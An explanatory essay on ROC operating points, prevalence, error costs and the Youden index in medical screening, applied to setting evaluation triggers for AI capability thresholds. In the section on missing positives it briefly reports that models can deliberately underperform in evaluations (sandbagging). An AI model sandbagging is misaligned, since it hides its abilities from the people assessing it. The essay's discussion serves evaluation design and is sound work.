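# Choosing the cutoff: ROC operating points, prevalence and error costs in screening, and their use for AI capability triggers

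## Screening tests, thresholds and AI triggers

A screening test identifies which people or objects in a large group, most of them fine, deserve a closer look. Mammograms do this for breast cancer, and luggage scanners do it for explosives. The raw result is nearly always a matter of degree, such as a pressure, a concentration or a rating of how suspicious an image looks, but the decision that follows is yes or no. Somebody therefore has to choose a *cutoff*, the score at or above which a case counts as positive. According to decision theory, the cutoff should depend on how common the condition is and how much harm each kind of mistake does, but many real programmes choose it in other ways.

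Since late 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have faced a similar choice when they test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They must decide which test results should trigger stronger safeguards.

### Two ways to be right and two to be wrong

A test can correctly flag a sick person (a true positive) or clear a healthy one (a true negative). It can also wrongly flag a healthy person (a false positive, or *false alarm*) or clear a sick one (a false negative, or *miss*). Errors happen because the scores of sick and healthy people overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, explain this with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and often goes with high pressure inside the eye. In their simplified version, a pressure reading below 10 always means a healthy eye and one above 40 always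 means a diseased eye, but a reading in between can come from either. With a cutoff of 10, a clinic would find virtually every case but also flag many healthy people. Raising the cutoff to 35 would leave very few false alarms, but the clinic would miss more than half of the sick.

Two rates describe how a test performs at a given cutoff. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and one minus sensitivity is the miss rate. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, and one minus specificity is the false-alarm rate. Each rate is calculated within one group, so neither measures how large the two groups are. *Prevalence*, also called the base rate, is the share of people tested who have the condition.

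A patient with a positive result usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the condition. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who do not have it. Both depend on prevalence, often more than people expect.

### A test for 10,000 people

Suppose that 10,000 people take a test and 100 of them are sick, a prevalence of 1%. Healthy people's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0, and sick people's scores follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the cutoff is 1, the test flags 84 of the 100 sick people and misses 16, so its sensitivity is 84%. It also clears 84% of the 9,900 healthy people, which leaves 1,571 false alarms. Of the 1,655 people with a positive result, only about 5% are sick.

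The negative predictive value is 99.8%, only 0.8 percentage points higher than the 99% chance that a person picked at random, with no test, is healthy.

A test's positive predictive value depends on prevalence. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were sick, the same test at the same cutoff would have a positive predictive value of 84%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, makes the same point about essays. A detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and machine texts can give badly wrong probabilities in a classroom where few students hand in machine-written work.

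The *likelihood ratio* separates what the test contributes from what prevalence contributes. It measures how much more probable a result is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For a positive result it equals sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which in the example is 0.841 / 0.159, or 5.3. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

odds of being sick after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

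Before the test, the odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 5.3 gives odds of 0.054, which is a probability of 5%, the same as the head count gave.

This formula strictly limits what tests for rare conditions can achieve, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out for tools that try to predict violent re-arrest. For a positive result to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against the condition, so at 1% prevalence it must be 99. This requirement follows from the definitions, so it applies to statistical models, neural networks and human judgement. *ASD-FEAT* (2026) describes a promising video-based method of screening infants for autism that falls far short of it. With 3.2% of children affected, a positive result was right only 12 to 13% of the time. That implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 4, when even odds would require 30.

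### Moving the cutoff

All of these figures depend on more than the test itself. Sensitivity and specificity both change when the cutoff moves, a point Metz (1978) stressed in *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* when objecting to "accuracy" as a summary of how good a test is. Here is the running example at four cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Sick people missed (of 100) | Healthy people flagged (of 9,900) | Positive predictive value |
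|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 84 | 13 | 54% |

Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but increases misses. At a cutoff of 3, the test finally gets past the limit just described and most of its positives are correct, but it misses 84 of the 100 sick people.

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. It bends up from the bottom left, where the cutoff is so strict that the test flags nobody, to the top right, where the test flags everybody. The point for the chosen cutoff is the *operating point*. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the curve to wartime work on detecting signals, though nobody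 plotted the two rates against each other until post-war radar theory. Tanner and Swets brought it into psychology, and radiologists adopted it from there, because finding a blurry tumour on an X-ray is also a problem of perceiving a faint signal.

A test that separates the two groups better has a curve that bows further towards the top left corner. The usual measure of this separation is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 0.92 in the running example and would be 0.5 for a coin toss.

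The curve also prevents the common mistake of confusing a lower cutoff with better accuracy. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, imagine one mammogram reader who catches 80% of cancers with a 20% false-alarm rate, and another who catches 95% with a 50% false-alarm rate. Without the curve, these rates don't show whether the second reader is better at spotting cancer or only more willing to say yes. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, as in the running example, the first pair of rates implies means 1.68 standard deviations apart and the second pair 1.64, so the readers are on nearly the same ROC curve and differ mainly in their cutoff.

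Lowering the cutoff slightly makes the test flag the people who scored just below it, some of them sick and some healthy. The slope of the ROC curve at that cutoff is the resulting gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate. Swets and colleagues show that this slope equals the likelihood ratio of that exact score, which is the height of the sick group's score distribution there divided by the height of the healthy group's. In the running example, the likelihood ratio for a score of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2), which is 1 at a score of 1, 7.4 at 2 and 55 at 3.

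This number is easily confused with the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is different. With the cutoff at 2, people who test positive have on average an 18% chance of being sick, because the group includes people with scores of 3 and 4. Someone who scored exactly 2 has a chance of about 7%, and this second figure matters when deciding whether to move the cutoff. A rule for choosing the cutoff in effect sets the slope at which to stop. Maximizing the Youden index means stopping where the slope is 1, while the cost-weighted method calculates the stopping slope from prevalence and the costs of error.

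### Evaluations, capability thresholds and triggers

An AI *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the common kinds in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The kind that needs the fewest resources checks whether a new model scores consistently lower, on biology questions for example, than an older one that its developer already judged safe to release. A more thorough kind focuses on bottlenecks. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, testers measure whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols. The most direct kind simulates a large part of an attack. Novices attempt a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare their success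 rates.

All of these give graded results, so a developer needs a line somewhere. In practice it needs two.

A *capability threshold* is the level of real dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The evaluation group METR found such thresholds in 9 of the 12 developer policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, included the ability to give novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. This threshold describes what would happen if such people had the model, not a score on a test.

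The other line is a cutoff on the test results. A *trigger* is the evaluation result that makes a developer treat a model as having reached, or being near, a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the resulting policies as having an "if-then" structure, in which stronger measures follow if a model crosses the capability threshold. That condition is about the model's ability, but a developer can act only on evidence of ability, so the policy needs a trigger.

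Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes dangerous capability levels from early-warning thresholds more clearly than most frameworks do. Its "Critical Capability Levels" are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its "alert thresholds" are set slightly earlier, to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They may draw on expert assessments as well as evaluation results. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google investigates how close it is to the critical level. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold without changing the critical level.

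In the glaucoma example, the capability threshold corresponds to having the disease, and the trigger to a pressure reading of, say, 30. Redrawing the capability threshold changes which models count as dangerous, and therefore the prevalence, while moving the trigger changes only how many models the test flags. A developer who wants a margin of safety can set the trigger low, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Medical writers add to the confusion between the two because they often call the cutoff, which corresponds to the trigger, a "decision threshold".

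A model's test score depends more on how it is measured than an eye's pressure does. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate of harmful outputs in a test depends on the model, the elicitation procedure (the prompts, tools and effort testers use to draw out an ability), the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and how they sampled. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. A trigger of 80% on some test therefore means little until the developer has also fixed the procedure.

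### The missing positives

We can only say that a test has a sensitivity of 84% if we know which of the people tested were sick. Swets and colleagues call surgery or autopsy, followed by analysis of the tissue, the "gold standard" for positive cases. For negative cases, doctors often rely on years of follow-up without symptoms. These labels can be wrong, because the pathologist may examine a different spot from the one the radiologist saw, or find a growth that was not there when the image was taken. Still, a hospital can go back to last decade's scans and count the cases it missed.

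No evaluated AI model has an agreed label saying that it could have enabled a catastrophe. Follow-up can supply a label for a patient, but it does not work the same way for a model. The capability threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards, and a developer that suspects a model is near the threshold will usually release it with safeguards or hold it back, so a year without incident does not show that the model was harmless. A high test score does not settle the label either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites evidence that leading models outdo PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols, but a label would have to establish whether such a result goes with the ability to bring about a real attack. Nor is a low score a dependable negative. The same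 document treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and judges current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can underperform in evaluations compared with other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments. Without agreed positive cases, evaluators cannot count misses or calculate the true positive rate, which is the vertical axis of the ROC curve.

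The dispute over using screening methods for AI triggers is about whether anyone can know a test's miss rate without real positives, perhaps by building or choosing substitutes for them, and whether anyone can state prevalence and error costs for AI models at all. Nuclear engineers can often start from historical rates of component failure, but numerical risk estimates for AI, where they exist, often come from consulting experts, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Kaur, who applies the odds formula directly to AI tests, describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as "contested and largely unmeasured".

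## The case for balanced cutoffs, and what they assume

When people can't agree on the prevalence or the error costs, one option is to choose the cutoff without them. Medical researchers routinely do this by testing people whose condition they already know, plotting the ROC curve and picking the cutoff that best balances sensitivity and specificity. The most common measure of balance is the Youden index, which *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) describes as one of the oldest and most widely used methods for choosing a cutoff.

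### The Youden index and its relatives

The Youden index, or J, is defined as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This equals sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test that flags sick and healthy people equally often. On a ROC graph, J is the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal, where a useless test would lie. The balanced criterion is to choose the cutoff where this distance is greatest.

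In the running example, that cutoff is 1, halfway between the means of the two groups. Sensitivity and specificity are both 84% there, so J is 0.68, with 16 misses and 1,571 false alarms. At a cutoff of 0 or 2, J falls to 0.48.

Some researchers prefer the point on the curve nearest the top left corner, where a perfect test would be. They minimise the distance

√((1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)²)

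Others choose the cutoff where sensitivity equals specificity, or where the product of the two is largest. All of these rules give a cutoff of 1 in the running example. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, report similar agreement among balanced methods whenever the scores follow two normal curves of equal width. They also tried four of the methods on real data for three markers of inflammatory bowel disease, and the cutoffs were consistent for two markers but not for the third.

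The two definitions can give very different cutoffs. Suppose the sick people's scores in the running example were twice as spread out, with a standard deviation of 2. J would then be highest at a cutoff of 1.24, where sensitivity is 65% and specificity is 89%. The two rates would be equal at 0.67, where both are 75%. So the Youden cutoff isn't always balanced in the ordinary sense, and an analyst who wants a balanced cutoff still has to choose a definition.

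### J as a summary of a test

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed the index as an objective way to rate tests and to decide whether two of them really differ in how well they separate sick people from healthy ones. It helps that J does not depend on prevalence, because researchers can then compare studies that recruited different proportions of sick people. Studies of a test for a rare disease usually recruit a much higher proportion of sick people than the general population contains, since researchers would otherwise have to test thousands of people to find a few dozen cases. The positive predictive value in such a sample is a poor guide to the test's value elsewhere.

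J also requires no judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Doctors and patients may disagree about that, and a statistician has no special authority to settle it. A laboratory may not yet know who will use its test or what they will do after a positive result.

J can still change with the *kind* of people in the study. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki give the example of a test for Alzheimer's disease, which doctors would mostly use on people with memory problems. If researchers measure its specificity on healthy volunteers instead, that figure will be badly biased, and so will J.

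Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, argue for wider use of the index. They point out that J needs only the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which published studies report more often than the raw data behind a ROC curve. They use J to check a 1998 study of 69 men with prostate cancer and 219 with benign enlargement of the prostate, which had reported that measuring the ratio of free to total PSA improved on the ordinary PSA blood test. They calculated a J of 0.46 for the ordinary test and 0.55 and 0.52 for the ratio at two cutoffs, and found no statistically significant differences among the three. This is a useful correction to a claim based on point estimates, although with only 69 cancers the comparison could have missed a real improvement.

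Their paper also illustrates what J leaves out. One hypothetical test has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 80%, and another has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Both have a J of 0.78. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, a negative result lowers the chance to 2% on the first test but only to 17% on the second. A positive result raises it to 83% on the first test and 98% on the second. The first test is therefore better for ruling out the disease, and the second is better for confirming it.

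AI researchers have found another use for J. Developers often compare models by how frequently their responses break a rule, and they rely on a "judge", typically another language model, to label the responses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why J is a natural measure of such a judge. If a share *x* of a model's responses truly break the rule, the share that the judge flags is

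*y* = sensitivity × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*)

If two models' true shares differ by Δ*x*, their flagged shares differ by J × Δ*x*. A judge with a J of 0.61 therefore shrinks a true gap of ten percentage points to about six.

In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges labelled the same 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Judge A found 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B found 47 and raised 69. Judge B had the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but Judge A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), and Collot and colleagues conclude that A is better. A's advantage is smaller than it looks, because its false alarms also add noise. At these rates, switching from B to A makes the measured gap between two models about 25% larger, but it also makes the random error about 24% larger. Across 100,000 simulated scenarios, though, choosing by J identified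 the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for choosing by accuracy.

The argument assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. This assumption fails if the judge favours models related to itself. Collot and colleagues also acknowledge that safety teams may care more about catching violations than about balance. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) uses J to summarise the performance of detectors of hazardous actions by coding agents, but fixes the cutoff at 0.5 beforehand and counts unnecessary interruptions separately.

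### The cost ratio hidden in J

Choosing a cutoff is a different task, because somebody will act on the results. People usually justify using J here by saying that it treats both errors as equally bad. Youden wrote in his original paper that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", in a passage that Smits (2010) quotes in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. Bujang (2026) gives much the same justification in *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*.

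The running example shows that this is wrong when the condition is rare. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the best cutoff would be the one with the fewest total mistakes. The Youden cutoff of 1 produces 1,587 mistakes (16 misses and 1,571 false alarms), while a cutoff of 3 produces 97 (84 misses and 13 false alarms).

J gives equal weight to the two error *rates*. In the example, one percentage point of sensitivity is one sick person, and one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is 99 healthy people. Maximising J therefore means accepting up to 99 false alarms to find one more sick person. For instance, cutoffs of 0 and 2 have the same J, but lowering the cutoff from 2 to 0 finds about 48 more sick people and flags about 4,725 more healthy ones, or 99 for each extra sick person found.

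Smits derives the general result. Let L be the *cost ratio*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, with each cost measured against the correct decision. Let P be the prevalence. If a false alarm costs one unit, the average cost of errors per person tested is

P × L × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

Maximising J is the same as minimising

(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)

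In the second expression the miss rate and the false-alarm rate have equal weight. Minimising the first expression amounts to the same thing only if its weights are equal too, which requires P × L = 1 − P, or

L = (1 − P) / P

At 1% prevalence this is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99 to 1. Here is the same test, with the same cutoff of 1, in four populations of 10,000 people each.

| Prevalence | Sick people | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged | Cost ratio that makes this cutoff optimal |
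|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 793 | 793 | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 159 | 1,428 | 9 to 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 16 | 1,571 | 99 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 1,585 | 999 to 1 |

The Youden cutoff is the same in every row, but the relative weight it implies for the two errors changes by a factor of almost 1,000. Both errors count equally only when half the people are sick. An analyst who uses J to avoid a value judgement still makes one, and the prevalence determines it. Smits doubts that anyone's real preferences work this way. He notes that lung cancer was less common in women than in men, but finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who therefore thinks that missing it is worse in a woman.

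A ratio of 99 to 1 may sometimes be reasonable. Smits notes that health systems tend to use screening tests where prevalence is low, and a positive result there may lead only to a doctor's appointment. Where prevalence is high, a positive result is more likely to lead to an invasive procedure, so false alarms do more harm. In these cases the implied ratio at least moves in the right direction, and Smits objects to using J by default. But low prevalence by itself doesn't make 99 a better ratio than 20 or 500.

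Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) are harsher in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calling the choice of a threshold by the Youden index "inconsistent with decision theory". In their terms, maximising J implicitly assumes that the *threshold probability*, the probability of disease above which acting is better than not acting, equals the prevalence. In the running example, a score of exactly 1 has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves a person's chance of being sick at 1%. The Youden rule flags everyone whose score makes them more likely than average to be sick, however small the average risk.

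For common conditions, this can make the rule too strict. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In their data, 49% of the tumours were malignant, so the Youden rule implies a threshold of 49% and a cost ratio of about 1 to 1. Doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which implies a ratio of 9 to 1, and consultations with clinicians in several countries produced a range from 5% to 40%, all below the Youden threshold.

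### J as a rule for action

The Youden index (J) remains common in practice. Bujang's guideline recommends giving priority to the Youden cutoff or a similar one for tests with an area under the ROC curve between 0.8 and 0.9. It also warns that J ignores the consequences of errors, and tells researchers to consider which error is more harmful. That advice is more useful than the recommendation based on area, because which error is worse doesn't depend on the area.

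In *Tree-Based Machine Learning for Diagnostic Classification of Dengue Fever* (2026), switching to the Youden cutoff raised one model's specificity from 38.5% to 45.8% but lowered its sensitivity from 96.2% to 91.4%. The model would miss 48 more of every 1,000 patients with dengue and give 73 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 patients without it. The switch increases J, but whether patients are better off depends on how many of them have dengue and what happens to those the model misses.

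Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, compared the Youden cutoff with cutoffs for particular purposes, using data from 1,094 people with Parkinson's who had taken a short cognitive test, scored out of 30, on repeated visits. Low scores are worse, so a score at or below the cutoff counts as positive. These are their results for dementia.

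| Method | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 23 | 78% | 86% | 11% |
| Matching the prevalence | 17 | 33% | 99% | 35% |
| Screening | 25 | 91% | 72% | 7% |
| Diagnosis | none | – | – | – |

The screening cutoff had to have a sensitivity and a negative predictive value of at least 80%. No cutoff met the standard for diagnosis, which required both specificity and positive predictive value to be at least 80%. The prevalence-matching method chooses the cutoff that brings the share of positive results closest to the share of visits with dementia. That cutoff misses two thirds of the cases, but it produces roughly as many false alarms as misses, so it suits researchers estimating how common dementia is.

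Choosing the cutoff that maximizes J in Zerenner and colleagues' data treats a missed case as about 43 times as bad as a false alarm, although they describe J as weighting the two errors equally. By Smits's formula, that ratio is the number of visits at which clinicians ruled out dementia (4,455) divided by the number at which they diagnosed it (104). Raising the cutoff from 17 to 23 finds about 47 more cases, with about 12 more false alarms for each, well below 43. Raising it again to 25 finds 14 more cases, with about 46 more false alarms for each, slightly above 43, so J is higher at 23 than at 25.

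Tests found impairment in at least one area of cognition at 27% of visits, so the implied ratio for that impairment is only 2.7 to 1. J produces a higher ratio for dementia only because dementia is rarer, although missing dementia may well be worse than missing a milder impairment. Zerenner and colleagues conclude that no cutoff is best for every use, and for decisions that affect patients they recommend weighing the benefits and harms in each situation.

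Even if the implied cost ratio is acceptable, the cutoff with the highest J may be unstable. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, warn that a cutoff chosen purely from the data can change when researchers draw another sample from the same population, especially a small one. This can happen with J because it is often nearly flat around its maximum. In the running example, J falls only from 0.68 to 0.67 if the cutoff moves from 1 to either 0.8 or 1.2. A small study could easily lead researchers to choose any of these values, but a cutoff of 0.8 flags 2,098 healthy people, while 1.2 flags 1,139.

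Smits argues that researchers who use J because they don't yet know the prevalence or the costs don't need a cutoff at that stage, and can report the area under the curve instead. Once somebody has to act on the results, he argues, even a rough judgement about which error is more important to avoid is enough to start choosing a cutoff deliberately.

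## Setting the cutoff from prevalence and the costs of error

Anyone who can estimate the prevalence and the cost ratio, L, can calculate the best cutoff directly. Swets and colleagues recount that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the method in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. Lusted promoted it to doctors in a 1968 book, and in 1978 Metz used it to find the best compromise between misses and false alarms on an ROC curve.

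### The cheapest point on the curve

Each of a test's four possible outcomes has an average cost. Call these costs H (for a hit, or true positive), M (miss), F (false alarm) and N (true negative), and let T be the cost of running the test. Hwang, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve*, set out Metz's method, which multiplies each cost by the probability of its outcome and adds them up. With prevalence P, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the expected cost per person is

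T + P × [H*s* + M(1 − *s*)] + (1 − P) × [F*f* + N(1 − *f*)]

Collecting the terms in *s* and *f* gives

constant − P(M − H) × *s* + (1 − P)(F − N) × *f*

The constant is the cost of running the test and flagging nobody. The second term is the saving from detecting sick people, and the third is the cost of false alarms.

Now lower the cutoff very slightly. The false-alarm rate rises by a small amount d*f*, and sensitivity rises by d*s*. The expected cost changes by

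−P(M − H) × d*s* + (1 − P)(F − N) × d*f*

As long as this is negative, lowering the cutoff saves money, lives or whatever unit the costs are in. At the best cutoff the two terms cancel, so

d*s*/d*f* = [(1 − P)/P] × [(F − N)/(M − H)]

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. On the right, M − H is the cost of a miss measured against the correct decision, and F − N is the same for a false alarm, so the last fraction is 1/L. This gives Metz's condition:

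slope at the best cutoff = [(1 − P)/P] × (1/L)

The slope equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the cutoff, so the condition determines which score to use as the cutoff. T has dropped out of the formula, so the price of a test may make it not worth running but doesn't affect where the cutoff should be. The formula also doesn't require an absolute value for the harm of a missed cancer, only its ratio to the harm of a false positive.

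The slope of a typical ROC curve falls steadily from left to right, so only one point satisfies the condition. The slope may not fall steadily when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. For two normal distributions of unequal width, the formula Hwang and colleagues give has two solutions, one of which can be a local maximum of cost, so an analyst should compare the actual costs at both.

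### Three cost ratios

In the running example, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is e^(2*x* − 2), and at 1% prevalence (1 − P)/P is 99. Setting the likelihood ratio equal to 99/L and solving for *x* gives

best cutoff = 1 + ½ ln(99/L)

Here are the results for three cost ratios, again for 10,000 people.

| Cost ratio (L) | Slope | Best cutoff | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Sick people missed (of 100) | Healthy people flagged (of 9,900) |
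|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 56 | 158 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,571 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | −0.16 | 98% | 56% | 2 | 5,565 |

The cutoff in the middle row is the Youden cutoff, as Smits's result implies. In the first row, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, yet the best cutoff misses more than half of the sick people. Lowering it slightly from 2.15 would flag ten more healthy people for each extra sick person found, which is exactly the break-even rate when L is 10, and lowering it further would add more harm from false alarms than it prevented from misses.

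The best cutoff falls as misses become more harmful and rises as the condition becomes rarer. In this example, multiplying L by ten lowers the best cutoff by 1.15, while multiplying the odds against the condition by ten raises it by the same amount. So even a terrible miss doesn't by itself justify a low cutoff. If one disease is ten times as harmful to miss as another, but the odds against it are also ten times as long, the same cutoff is right for both. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gives a practical reason for a strict cutoff when a disease is rare: false positives burden patients and the health system with unnecessary follow-up examinations and treatments.

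The US National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example that measures benefit and harm in years of life. Early detection of a disease, perhaps a slow-growing cancer, gains a patient half a year. A false positive shortens life by 0.05 years on average, because many of the people screened have severe lung disease that makes surgery dangerous. L is therefore 10. At 10% prevalence the best slope is 0.9, which gives the example's test a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. At 1% prevalence the best slope is 9.9, and sensitivity falls to 42% and the false-alarm rate to 1%.

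Among 10,000 people with 1% prevalence, the stricter cutoff finds 42 cases, gaining 21 years of life, and causes about 99 false positives, losing 5 years. The looser cutoff finds 80 cases, gaining 40 years, but causes 1,683 false positives, losing 84. A programme that copied the looser cutoff from a clinic where the disease was ten times as common would therefore lose more years of life than it gained.

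### The same rule as a probability

The rule is simpler for a doctor who already has an estimate of a patient's probability of disease, *p*. If a false alarm costs one unit, leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of *p* × L, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Acting is better when *p* × L is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1/(1 + L)

This value, the threshold probability, is 9.1% when L is 10, 1% when L is 99 and 0.1% when L is 1,000. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because *p* already takes it into account. In the running example, a score of 2.15 has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 1 to 10, a probability of 9.1%. A cutoff of 2.15 on the score is therefore the same rule as a threshold of 9.1% on the probability.

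Pauker and Kassirer developed this approach for ordinary medical practice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor can often withhold treatment, treat immediately or order a test first, so they derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test first between the two.

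Suppose the test in the running example is free and harmless but has a fixed cutoff of 1, and L is 10. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 5.3, and a negative result divides them by 5.3. A patient whose chance of disease starts below about 2% will still be under 9.1% after a positive result. One who starts above about 35% will still be over 9.1% after a negative result. In both cases the test can't change what the doctor should do. If the test has risks or costs of its own, the range in which it is useful narrows.

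Wynants and colleagues show where values for the costs of error might come from, using ADNEX, a risk model for ovarian tumours that combines the patient's age, a blood marker, ultrasound findings and other information. They measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 15 | 5 |
| Do not operate | 95 | 0 |

Finding a cancer still has a cost of 15, because some patients die anyway and treatment does harm. The benefit of finding a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80. The cost of an unnecessary operation is 5, so L is 80/5 = 16 and the threshold probability is 1/17, or about 6%.

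In the data, 41% of the tumours were malignant, so a threshold equal to the prevalence would be 41%. At that threshold, the model's sensitivity was 83% and its specificity was 88%. At a threshold of 6%, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity was 61%. For every 1,000 patients, lowering the threshold from 41% to 6% would find about 62 more cancers and lead to about 159 more unnecessary operations, or 2.6 for each additional cancer found. If 16 unnecessary operations per additional cancer are acceptable, the lower threshold is much better.

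The formula only works if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease. With equal error costs, the formula sets the threshold at 50%, but Wynants and colleagues found that ADNEX made the fewest total errors at 31%. Their figures for the two thresholds imply that about 60% of the patients with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer. The model's predictions in this range were too low, so a surgeon who used a 50% threshold would leave alone many patients who were more likely than not to have cancer.

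### Net benefit and decision curves

A hospital choosing between tests needs to know how much good each one does, and also whether it does any good at all. *Net benefit* measures this by subtracting the harm of false alarms from the number of true positives:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of people tested and *t* is the threshold probability. The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 1/L, so if L is 10, ten false positives cancel out one true positive. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to the American philosopher Peirce, whose original formula was the "profit" from true positives minus the "loss" from false positives.

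The cutoff with the highest net benefit also minimises expected cost. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) contrasts this cutoff with the Youden cutoff in a figure, which gives the slope of the ROC curve at the best point as [(1 − P)/P] × [*t*/(1 − *t*)]. This is Metz's condition with 1/L written as *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold probability.

We can also use net benefit to compare a test with two policies that need no test, acting on everyone and acting on no one. Here are the figures for the running example, in true positives per 10,000 people.

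| Policy | L = 10 | L = 99 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff of 2.15 | 28 | 43 | 44 |
| Cutoff of 1 | −73 | 68 | 83 |
| Cutoff of −0.16 | −458 | 42 | 93 |
| Flag everyone | −890 | 0 | 90 |

When L is 10, using the Youden cutoff of 1 is worse than not testing. It finds 84 sick people, but its 1,571 false alarms do as much harm as missing about 157. When L is 1,000, it is worse than flagging everyone. It is better than both policies only if L is between about 19 and 525. Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve are the same in all three columns, so they don't show when the cutoff is better than either policy.

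Even with the best cutoff, the test is much less useful at some cost ratios than at others. When L is 1,000, the best cutoff has a net benefit of 93, only 3 more than flagging everyone. If the test were expensive or unpleasant, it would make more sense to skip it and treat everyone.

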